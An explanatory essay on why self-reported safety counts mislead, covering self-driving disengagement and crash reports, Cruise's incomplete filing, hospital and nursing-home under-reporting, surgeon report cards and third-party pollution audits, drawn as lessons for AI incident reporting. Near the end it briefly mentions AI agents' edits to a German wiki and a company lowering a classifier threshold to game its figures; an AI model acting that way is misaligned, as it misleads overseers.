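California's tally of critical safety incidents at AI labs leaves out most failures that hurt nobody. But from 2014 until April 2026, the state required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report certain failures even when no crash followed.

### Miles per disengagement

Every year, companies told the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) how many miles their test cars had driven autonomously and how often they had disengaged. The state's rules defined a disengagement as a car leaving autonomous mode because its technology had failed or the test driver had to take control for safety. Journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement. Automotive Fleet, for example, reported that Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, had the most miles per disengagement in 2018 and Apple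 the fewest.

The 2017 figures below come from The Robot Report, and the 2019 figures come from The Verge Today's *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*.

| Year | Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Waymo | 353,000 | 63 | 5,596 |
| 2018 | Waymo | 1.26 million | about 110 | about 11,000 |
| 2019 | Waymo | 1.45 million | about 110 | about 13,200 |
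| 2019 | Cruise | 831,000 | about 68 | about 12,200 |
| 2019 | Aurora | 13,400 | about 142 | about 94 |
| 2020 | Cruise | 770,000 | 27 | 28,520 |

If miles driven per disengagement measured reliability, Aurora's cars would have been 140 times less reliable than Waymo's in 2019, and Cruise's would have become more than twice as reliable the next year. All three companies rejected the metric in early 2020. Cruise called it a "myth" that disengagements showed whether a car was ready for commercial use. A year later, Cruise advertised its 28,520 miles per disengagement on its own blog, as The Robot Report noted. In its first report, quoted by Consumer Watchdog, Google had similarly highlighted a rise from 785 to 5,318 miles within a year.

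The ranking was misleading mainly because each company decided which events counted. In its first report, Google listed 341 disengagements but acknowledged that its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. Critics cited in VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* said the definition gave companies room to withhold events. Even the DMV described its own rule inconsistently. The legal definition covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety, but the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules says the old rule required companies to report all deactivations, including routine ones.

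When the counts are small, a few such judgements can change the result substantially. If Cruise had decided that nine of its 27 disengagements in 2020 were precautionary, its average would have risen from 28,520 miles per disengagement to about 42,800.

Companies also chose where to drive, which affected their reported miles per disengagement. Suppose a car disengages once every 20,000 miles in quiet suburbs and once every 2,000 miles downtown. Using this same car, a company that does 90% of its testing in the suburbs will report about 10,500 miles per disengagement, and one that splits its testing equally will report about 3,600. A company therefore looked worse if it tested on the streets where it had the most to learn. It also looked worse if its test drivers were cautious, because taking over at the first sign of trouble added disengagements that might not have occurred if the driver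 had waited to see what the car would do.

A company could avoid reporting by classifying its system as driver assistance. The industry grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and the reporting rule applied only to Level 3 and above, where the car can do all the driving in at least some conditions. Tesla classified the Full Self-Driving software it sold to customers as Level 2 because the driver had to supervise it, so the reports left out the miles those customers drove and the times they had to intervene. The new rules make this harder by letting the DMV consider the manufacturer's demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media coverage when it decides whether a car is autonomous.

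The disengagement reports also left out cars that had moved from testing to commercial service, so they covered a smaller share of a company's driving as it became more successful. In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the California DMV said that companies logged just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, and warned that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and September 2025, more than half of them with passengers, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

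### What replaced disengagements

The California DMV abolished the reports on 28 April 2026 because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Its *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out what companies must now submit, with the first monthly reports due in August and the first quarterly ones in September.

| New figure | What it covers | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second that cuts speed by 3 m/s or more, where the limit is at least 35 mph | Test fleets |
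| Immobilisations | A driverless car stuck in a traffic lane until a person drives or retrieves it | Driverless fleets, in testing or service |
| System failures | A person takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably | Cars with a test driver, and Level 3 cars in service |
| Miles travelled | Distance driven | All fleets |
| Police notices | Alleged traffic violations | All fleets |

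The braking rule leaves much less to the company's judgement, because the car's sensors can show whether an event met the threshold. A company could still lower its count by programming its cars to brake more gently, which would be dangerous if a child ran into the road. Police officers write the notices of traffic violations, so a company can't decide that a violation wasn't worth recording, although the company itself must forward the notice to the DMV.

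Like the old reports, the system-failure figure depends on the company's own judgment. The company must decide whether the test driver took over because of a malfunction or out of caution, and only malfunctions count. The DMV adopted this definition after commenters complained that the old reports included too many routine events. The complaint was reasonable, but a company that classes doubtful takeovers as caution will still look safer.

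Before the immobilisation reports, the DMV learned of stranded cars only from social media and the news. Companies must now report how long each car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Outsiders can combine these reports with the mileage reports to calculate an immobilisation rate for a commercial fleet, which they could never do with disengagements.

### The federal crash reports

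The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, asked companies for crash reports instead. It served its Standing General Order on 108 companies in June 2021 and required the reports within 24 hours, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

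Companies now have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The same deadline applies if any vehicle needs towing after a crash, but only for self-driving cars, not for driver assistance. Companies must report less serious crashes of self-driving cars monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. If the damage is probably lower, they must report the crash only if the self-driving car was the only vehicle involved or hit something itself.

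The order covers any crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Without this rule, a company could leave out a crash because its software had switched off just beforehand. In 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its system shutting down.

A company also can't delay a report by saying it is still checking the facts, because it has "notice" of a crash as soon as it receives an allegation from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit.

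The crash counts that companies report to NHTSA can't be used to rank them. In the first ten months of reports, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes involving driver assistance, or about 70%. Tesla had far more such cars on the road than most of its rivals, and its cars sent crash data to the company automatically. Other manufacturers often learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns of this surveillance bias. It also notes that companies need not report their mileage or number of vehicles, so the agency doesn't adjust the counts for either.

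Dividing by mileage would not be enough, as this invented example shows.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 100 million | 20 million |
| Reportable crashes | 200 | 80 |
| Share the company learns about | 100% | 25% |
| **Crashes reported** | **200** | **20** |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 2 | 1 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 2 | 4 |

Company A reports ten times as many crashes as Company B and has twice the reported crash rate, but its cars actually crash half as often. Missed crashes distort comparisons much less among fully self-driving fleets, because their operators have sensors on every car and would rarely miss a crash.

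Crash counts from different years aren't comparable either. Before June 2025, companies had to report crashes of self-driving cars that caused any property damage. They can now omit a crash in which another driver bumps their car and does $500 of damage. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to California between 2018 and 2022, so the change may remove many minor crashes from the count without making the roads safer. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objected that the new order dropped some reports and did little about under-reporting.

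The total is also a poor measure of severity. Companies reported 927 crashes in the 12 months before the Assembly's June 2026 hearing. Of the more than 2,000 reported since 2021, 218 caused injuries, seven of them serious, and two people died.

### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect her underneath and misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7 miles per hour, and she was seriously injured.

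By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's findings, which Cruise published. Some of them briefed NHTSA, the DMV and the mayor's office that day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed.

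That afternoon Cruise filed its one-day crash report with NHTSA. The form called for a description of events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise's account ended when the car first stopped. The ten-day report also left out what happened next. Cruise first described the dragging in an updated report on 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

The DMV said it had by then learned of the dragging from another government agency, according to notes on the law firm's report by the programmer Dan Luu. On 18 October, an official at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services, asked Cruise whether there was any more relevant information. Cruise's representative did not mention the dragging, according to a declaration filed with the CPUC. The commission received the video the next day in reply to a formal data request, its analyst testified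 (Dilgassa, 2023).

| Authority | Date | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Suspension of driverless permits |
| Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 a day for 15 days |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting |
| Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

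Cruise had first offered the commission $75,000, and Carrier Management (2024) reported the final amount. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a subsidiary of General Motors. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It never regained permission to run driverless cars in California, its chief executive and other senior staff left, and General Motors eventually closed the robotaxi service.

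How deliberate the omission was remains disputed. Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead them. Cruise had also given NHTSA a copy of the full video on 3 October, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hide the dragging from that agency. But Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of submitting a false record with intent to influence a federal investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

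Cruise reported the crash on time but did not fully describe the dragging. The omission did not affect the crash count, because a full report would also have counted as one crash. Regulators discovered the omission only because they could compare the written account with a video and with one another's information. California's AI law requires companies to report even less detail about an incident, and there may be no video of it.

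Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the written account of a crash confidential, so a reader of the agency's public data might not have noticed a missing detail either. When Cruise reviewed its earlier reports for the settlement, it found four more that lacked necessary details, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The settlement also required Cruise to report its mileage by zip code, which the general order doesn't require of any company.

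### Crash rates against human drivers

While regulators collected counts, researchers developed a more useful comparison. They divide a company's crashes by its miles and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers in similar places, counting only crashes of similar severity. This matching serves the same purpose as risk adjustment in hospital statistics. The comparison is most convincing when the crash data come from insurers or the police, because then the company can't choose which events to include.

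*Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024), a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared Waymo's cars with human-driven ones using liability claims, which people file when they think a driver owes them for damage or injury. The study covered 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. The human benchmark came from Swiss Re's data on more than 500,000 claims.

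| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 78 | 9 | 88% |
| Bodily injury | 26 | 2 | 92% |

The 92% reduction in injury claims is based on two claims. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%, and even the low end would be a large improvement. People can also file claims long after a crash, and three more injury claims would have lowered the reduction to 81%.

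The average human driver is arguably a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. The study partly addressed this by also comparing Waymo with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, many of which have automatic braking. The reductions were only slightly smaller, at 86% and 90%. The study had no separate benchmark for sober, attentive drivers.

Waymo's cars and the human drivers may also have driven on different roads. Swiss Re assigned human drivers to an area by where they lived rather than where they drove, and the human mileage included freeways, which Waymo's driverless service mostly avoided at the time. Including freeways may have made Waymo look worse, since cars crash less often per mile on freeways than on city streets.

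Liability claims also leave out some of the harm from crashes. If another driver is entirely to blame for hitting a Waymo car, the injured people will usually claim against that driver. Waymo could also keep minor cases out of the data by paying for damage such as a dented door directly, though this would be harder with serious injuries.

In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared all of Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, regardless of fault, with police records of human crashes in the same areas. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Only the human benchmark came from outside the company. Waymo's crash data came from the reports it files with NHTSA, so the result depends on Waymo reporting honestly.

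NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so the researchers raised the human injury crash rate to allow for this. The correction is reasonable because Waymo has to report crashes that an ordinary driver might not, but without it, an 80% reduction in the injury crash rate would be about 71%.

Neither study can show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people per mile. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to demonstrate this. If human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet with the same death rate would have a 5% chance of driving *n* miles without one when

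e^(−1.09*n*/100,000,000) = 0.05,

which gives *n* = 275 million miles. That is almost five times the distance in the larger Waymo study, and a single death would raise it further. A company that changed its software substantially along the way would also have to argue that the earlier miles still counted.

Waymo employees helped write both studies, and Waymo supplied the mileage. California's new rules require commercial fleets to report their miles to the state every quarter and their crashes in the federal format. An independent researcher could then calculate Waymo's crash rate in California without relying on figures the company chose to publish, though Waymo would still supply both the mileage and the crash data.

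## Quality reporting by hospitals and nursing homes

Waymo's safety record is easier to believe because some of the evidence came from an insurer. American health researchers have used similar outside evidence for decades. Hospitals keep detailed medical records and bill insurers for treatment, so investigators can count injuries themselves and compare their counts with what a hospital or nursing home reported.

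### Harm that hospitals did not record

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, requires hospitals to track harm to patients. Hospitals rely heavily on incident reporting systems, in which staff report when something goes wrong. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has twice measured how much harm hospitals "capture", or record in their own systems.

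HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used a random sample of 780 Medicare patients discharged from hospital in October 2008. Coders and nurses screened the medical records, and physicians reviewed the 420 cases with signs of possible harm. Investigators then asked the hospitals whether they had captured each event the physicians identified. They repeated the exercise for patients discharged in October 2018, and the inspector general published the results in July 2025.

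| | October 2008 | October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sampled | 780 | 770 |
| Patients harmed | 27% | 25% |
| Harm events found | 302 | 299 |
| Events that hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | – | 16% |

The share of patients harmed barely changed, but the number of events hospitals captured more than doubled. Anyone who saw only the hospitals' tallies would have concluded that care had become much more dangerous. The number rose partly because the first study counted only events from incident reporting systems, while the second included other kinds of surveillance. Hospitals found 54% of the events they captured in 2018 by reviewing medical records, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

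Hospitals were no better at reporting serious harm than minor harm. In the 2008 sample, staff reported only two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. They reported every fall, but only one of 17 catheter-related events. Falls are sudden and hard to overlook, whereas infections develop over days.

Concealment was probably not the main cause. Administrators told the investigators that staff hadn't regarded 62% of the 2008 events as reportable, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. None of the hospitals they interviewed kept a list of events that staff had to report. In the 2018 sample, staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm. Some hospitals required staff to report only serious injuries and deaths, according to *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* (Becker's Hospital Review), so their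 tallies would be lower than those of a hospital that recorded everything. The true capture rates may be somewhat higher than those in the table, because hospitals were answering questions about events two to five years old and may have lost some of the paperwork.

Regulators learned of even fewer events. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that hospitals should have reported 15 of the 94 captured events to Medicare or a state, but had reported only five of those. Hospitals sent state systems one of the eight reports they owed them, and two of the seven missing reports concerned events that contributed to a patient's death. One hospital did not report a gut infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, although it had developed more than three days after admission.

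Fifteen events are too few for a precise estimate, but they show how underreporting compounds. If hospitals capture 35% to 51% of reportable events and then report a third of those, regulators will learn of only 12% to 17%. California's count of critical safety incidents also depends on an AI company first noticing an event and then deciding that it qualifies.

### Falls in nursing homes

Medicare's Care Compare website publishes the share of each nursing home's long-stay residents who had a fall with major injury, such as a broken bone. The homes supply the data themselves. But a resident with a broken hip usually goes to hospital, and the hospital, which has no stake in the nursing home's rating, sends Medicare a bill that records the injury and its cause.

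*Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement* (Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry, 2020) compared hospital bills for major injury falls from 2011 to 2015 with the nursing homes' own assessments. It counted only residents who returned to the same home within a day of leaving hospital, so the home almost certainly knew about the injury. The homes had reported 57.5% of these 150,828 falls, including 59.0% of those by white residents and 46.4% of those by other residents.

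Nursing homes also have to record falls from the month before a resident moved in, which don't count against them. They recorded 94.3% of these falls, although they had to learn about them from relatives and old medical records. Sanghavi and colleagues suggest that homes may under-report falls for which they could be blamed, or that paperwork at admission may be more reliable than paperwork at discharge. Homes were also more likely to record a fall than to record that it had caused a major injury, so some may have reported the fall without knowing how bad it was.

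The published rates were almost useless for comparing homes. Their correlation with rates based on hospital bills was 0.22, so one explains only about 5% of the variation in the other. The two rates don't cover exactly the same falls, so the correlation would have been imperfect even if every home had reported every fall.

The inspector general found little improvement a decade later. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) identified 42,236 serious falls in the year to June 2023, of which the homes had failed to report 18,369. Homes with the lowest published fall rates left out almost two-thirds of their falls, compared with about one-third at homes with the highest rates. One large home in New York had 13 serious falls and reported three. Its published rate was 1.3%, well below the national average of 3.4%, and it had the top rating of five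 stars.

This pattern is partly arithmetic, since a home that omits falls will have a lower published rate than an equally dangerous home that reports them all, but the rates still mislead families choosing a home. The same problem affects other measures. According to McKnight's Long-Term Care News, a follow-up study by Sanghavi found that homes that reported a smaller share of their pressure ulcers had higher ratings.

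Medicare plans to add hospital bills to the measure. Half of its expert panel preferred to use the bills only to correct the severity of falls that a home had already recorded, while the other half also wanted to add falls that appear only in the bills. Under the first option, a home could still keep a fall out of its rate by never recording it. HHS OIG lists both of its recommendations as open, with an update due in January 2027.

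### Hospitals that look harder find more

Under-reporting makes careless organisations look safe. Organisations that check carefully for harm can also look dangerous, because they find more of it. The best evidence for this effect, called surveillance bias, comes from blood clots after surgery. Many clots cause no obvious symptoms, so a hospital finds them only if it scans the patient.

*Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) studied 954,926 Medicare patients who had major operations at 2,786 hospitals. It divided the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned for clots.

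| | Hospitals that scanned least | Hospitals that scanned most |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per 1,000 patients | 32 | 167 |
| Clots found per 1,000 patients | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| Clots found per 100 scans | about 16 | about 8 |

The hospitals that scanned patients for clots most often had a clot rate 2.7 times as high as those that scanned least, even after adjustment for how ill their patients were. The researchers also scored hospitals on signs of quality such as size and accreditation. The top quarter gave preventive treatment to 95.5% of eligible patients, compared with 93.3% in the bottom quarter. Yet the top quarter had a higher clot rate, at 6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8, so patients who chose a hospital by its clot rate would have tended to avoid the better ones.

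Reporting the number of clots found per scan doesn't solve the problem. It would reverse the ranking and make the hospitals that scanned most look twice as good as the others, although their lower rate may only mean that they scanned many patients who seemed well.

The hospitals could also have scanned more because their patients had more clots. *Association between hospital imaging use and venous thromboembolism events rates* (Ju, Chung and colleagues, 2014) tested this with detailed clinical data from 208 hospitals, which allowed a better adjustment for illness than billing data. Clot rates still rose from 1.13% in the group of hospitals that scanned least to 1.92% in the group that scanned most, and no other hospital characteristic was significantly associated with clot rates. The gap was smaller than in the first study, so differences between patients may explain part of the original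 result.

The evidence that the hospitals with more clots gave better care is weaker. Their rate of preventive treatment was only about two percentage points higher, and an editorial published with the 2013 study, quoted by MDedge, argued that many patients receiving such treatment were unlikely to benefit. Whichever hospitals were better, their clot counts can't be compared if one scans five times as often as another. The same is true of incident counts from two AI companies that monitor their models to different degrees. Researchers could count a hospital's scans from its bills, but outsiders have no similar record of how hard an AI company looks for incidents.

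American authorities still use the clot measure to rank and penalise hospitals. In *The role of early venous duplex screening in improving patient safety indicator-12*, Surti, Matthews and colleagues (2026) propose scanning some high-risk patients on arrival, so that hospitals aren't blamed for clots that patients already had. Of 196 patients counted against one Los Angeles hospital, 41 had a clot on a scan within 48 hours of admission. Excluding all 41 would reduce the hospital's count by 21% without preventing any clots. Scanning on arrival can therefore improve a hospital's record, even though scanning after surgery makes it look worse.

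### Heart surgery report cards

In 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, and it later published rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania soon did the same. Supporters hoped that patients would choose better surgeons and that poor performers would improve. Critics feared that surgeons would refuse the sickest patients.

Suppose a surgeon has 90 ordinary patients with a 2% risk of dying after surgery, and 10 very sick ones whose risk is 15% with surgery and 30% without it. The surgeon might be tempted to refuse the very sick patients, because operating only on the others would lower the expected death rate after surgery from 3.3% to 2%.

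| | Surgeon operates on everyone | Surgeon refuses the 10 sickest |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 100 | 90 |
| Expected deaths after surgery | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Published death rate | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| Expected deaths among refused patients | 0 | 3.0 |
| **Total expected deaths** | **3.3** | **4.8** |

To remove this temptation, both states used risk adjustment. Statisticians estimate each patient's chance of dying from age, heart function and other illnesses, and add these up to get the number of deaths expected from an average surgeon. Then

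risk-adjusted rate = (actual deaths ÷ expected deaths) × statewide death rate.

If the risk estimates were perfect, the surgeon in the example would gain nothing by refusing anyone, because expected deaths would fall as much as actual ones. But if the statisticians put the sickest patients' risk at 10% instead of 15%, a surgeon who operated on everyone would have 3.3 actual deaths against 2.8 expected, and would look 18% worse than average. Refusing the sickest patients would bring the surgeon back to average. Surgeons who know something about a patient that the formula leaves out still have a reason to choose among patients.

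Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better*, looked for such selection by comparing Medicare patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. They found that after the report cards appeared, hospitals in the two states offered severely ill patients fewer bypass operations and instead used less effective treatments that the report cards didn't cover. Patients and hospitals were also better matched. They concluded that, on balance, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients, "at least in the short run". Their results include the kind of deaths in the fourth row of the table because they followed everyone at risk of needing surgery, including people who never had it.

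Other researchers reached a more favourable conclusion. Peterson and colleagues reported in 1998 that deaths among Medicare patients after bypass surgery fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. They found no sign that more New Yorkers had to leave the state for surgery. However, they counted deaths only among patients who had the operation, and that figure can fall because surgeons improve or because they turn away the sickest patients. When Schneider and Epstein surveyed heart surgeons in Pennsylvania in the mid-1990s, 63% said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

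Both effects probably occurred. Some hospitals' improvements are hard to explain by patient selection. St Peter's Hospital in Albany, for example, found from the state's data that its excess deaths were mostly among emergency patients, began stabilising them before surgery, and then had far fewer deaths. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) concludes from Dranove's work and a later study that report cards improve quality only when they are public. But surgeons also have the strongest reason to avoid difficult patients when their results are public.

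### Recording extra diagnoses

Hospitals can also improve their scores through risk adjustment, because the expected number of deaths depends on the illnesses they record. The New York results that Hannan and colleagues published in 1994 show how large this effect can be.

| New York bypass patients | 1989 | 1992 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual death rate | 3.52% | 2.78% | −21% |
| Expected death rate | 2.62% | 3.54% | +35% |
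| Risk-adjusted death rate | 4.17% | 2.45% | −41% |

New York could report that risk-adjusted deaths had fallen by 41%, but only about half of that drop came from fewer patients dying. The rest came from patients being recorded as much sicker than before. Green and Wintfeld pointed out in 1995 that the recorded share of patients with chronic lung disease had risen from about 7% to 17% in two years, far too fast for the disease itself to have become that much more common.

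Recording more diagnoses can be honest. Before the report cards, a surgeon had little reason to note a patient's mild emphysema, so the 1989 records may have been incomplete and the later ones more accurate. Hospitals could also have been operating on sicker patients as techniques improved. But Dranove and colleagues measured illness by the cost of patients' hospital care in the year before surgery, which a surgeon couldn't raise by recording more diagnoses. By that measure, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became healthier relative to those in other states.

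New York responded by checking samples of medical records and investigating hospitals that reported unusually high rates of a risk factor. It could do this because a diagnosis such as lung disease leaves evidence in the chart. An AI company could reasonably ask for a similar allowance if its users were unusually vulnerable, since a companion app will probably have more suicidal users than a coding assistant. But the evidence of vulnerability would usually come from the company's own classifier, and the company could make its users look more vulnerable by lowering the classifier's threshold.

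### England's four-hour target

In the early 2000s the government required hospitals in England to admit, transfer or send home almost every emergency department patient within four hours. It published hospital ratings, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined the results of such targets in the English health service.

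The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from about 23% in 2002 to about 5% by the spring of 2004, according to the National Audit Office. However, only 77% of patients surveyed by an independent body in 2004–05 said they had spent less than four hours there, whereas the official figure was 96%. Faulty memory could explain this gap of 19 percentage points only if patients misremembered their waits very often.

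Bevan and Hood describe several ways hospitals could meet the target without treating people sooner. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations during the week when the government measured performance. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside the building so the clock started later. As Goodhart's law would predict, the measure became less reliable once managers' careers depended on it.

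Even so, the target may have saved lives. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye estimated in a 2018 study that it cut the affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and their death rate by 14%. They studied the unusual spike in patients who left at 3 hours and 55 minutes, just before the four-hour limit. The spike reflected distorted decisions, since doctors admitted some patients to hospital wards mainly to meet the limit, but many of those patients also received care sooner than they otherwise would have. Evidence that an organisation has gamed a target therefore doesn't prove that the target did more harm than good.

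### Re-reading the records behind infection reports

American hospitals must report certain infections to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Medicare withholds 1% of payments from the hospitals with the worst records on these infections and other complications. Some states send auditors to check the reports.

The auditors ask the laboratory for a list of all patients whose blood tested positive for bacteria. They then read those patients' charts, without knowing which cases the hospital reported, and apply the CDC's written definition. This allows them to find missing cases as well as false reports.

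Connecticut's health department audited hospitals' reports of bloodstream infections linked to central lines, tubes that deliver drugs into a large vein. Backman, Melchreit and Rodriguez described the results in 2010. The auditors reviewed 476 possible infections from the last three months of 2008 at the state's 30 acute-care hospitals.

| | Auditors found a central-line infection | Auditors found none |
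|---|---|---|
| Hospital reported it | 23 | 4 |
| Hospital did not report it | 25 | 424 |

The hospitals' reports had a precision of 85% but a recall of only 48%. Accuracy was 94%, because nearly all of the possible infections had some other cause. A regulator who checked only the 27 reported cases would have judged the reports quite good and missed more than half of the infections.

Medicare's own checks were less demanding. In a 2017 report, the inspector general found that almost 99% of the hospitals Medicare had checked passed, and that they needed a score of only 75% to do so. Medicare had not chosen any of the hospitals on the basis of suspicious figures, and the inspector general warned that this made gaming harder to find.

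Even an auditor with the full laboratory list can't find an infection that nobody tested for. In 2015 Medicare and the CDC reminded hospitals to follow the official definitions, after hearing that some were not testing patients who showed signs of infection. They had also heard that others were testing patients without symptoms on arrival, so that they could classify later infections as already present, or letting administrators overrule the staff who identified infections.

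Central-line infections did become less common. The CDC reported that they fell 46% between 2008 and 2013, before the 1% penalty began in late 2014, and hospitals had adopted well-tested prevention methods, such as checklists for inserting the tubes. The figure comes from the hospitals' own reports, so the true fall was larger if audits such as Connecticut's led hospitals to report a larger share of their infections, and smaller if hospitals tested less.

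### What investigators would lack at an AI company

These audits worked partly because the CDC had defined a central-line infection in enough detail for an outsider to apply the definition to a patient's chart. AI companies have no comparable definition of a harmful conversation or a successful jailbreak. But hospitals have such detailed definitions only for particular events. Becker's Hospital Review quotes the inspector general as saying that definitions of harm in general "vary widely across hospitals", which is closer to the situation at AI companies.

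Investigators could also rely on records staff had written to treat patients. A nurse who never files an incident report will still note the patient's fever. An AI company's logs can be even better evidence, because they contain the user's exact words and the model's reply. But the company decides how long to keep them, subject to privacy law and its promises to users, and California's frontier AI law gives the state no routine access to them.

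The nursing-home studies also had a second record held by a different organisation, because hospitals bill for treating injuries such as broken hips. Outside records exist for some of the AI incidents of 2026, including the Hugging Face break-in and the agents' edits to the German wiki. They usually do not exist for failures that affect only the user and the model, such as when a chatbot fails to show a crisis line to a suicidal user.

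Harm in hospitals is common enough to detect in a small sample. Physicians found 299 harmful events among 770 patients, a quarter of whom had been harmed. Harmful conversations with AI systems are probably much rarer, so investigators would need a far larger random sample to find them.

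## Experiments and models on auditing self-reported figures

The audits of hospitals and nursing homes measured how much harm went unreported, but they didn't test ways to make reports more accurate. The best field evidence on that comes from Gujarat, India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how factories' auditors were chosen, paid and checked (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

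### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution control board. Under the original system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke. The board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. A factory that filed no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

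Audit prices suggested that many auditors weren't doing the work. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average (roughly $500 at the time), but a full set of samples and laboratory tests at a textile factory cost about 40,000.

The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 factories that needed this kind of audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Most of them made textiles. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system, which had four parts:

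- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within about two weeks. These repeat measurements are back-checks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

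The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of those factories without warning their auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 73% of factories emitted between 75% and 100% of the legal limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but back-checks found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the limit, while back-checks found that 59% were.

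Pollution varies from day to day, so a single audit that differs from its back-check is weak evidence of false reporting. The clustering of audit readings just below the legal limit is much harder to explain innocently. The back-check readings did not cluster there, as they would have if factories had cut their pollution only as far as the law required. The back-checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors did. Apparently some auditors wrote down a figure just under the limit because it was cheaper than measuring, even when the true figure would have looked better.

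Across all pollutants, 56% of back-checks were within the limit, while auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. False reporting continued under the new system, with auditors placing 39% of factories just under the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

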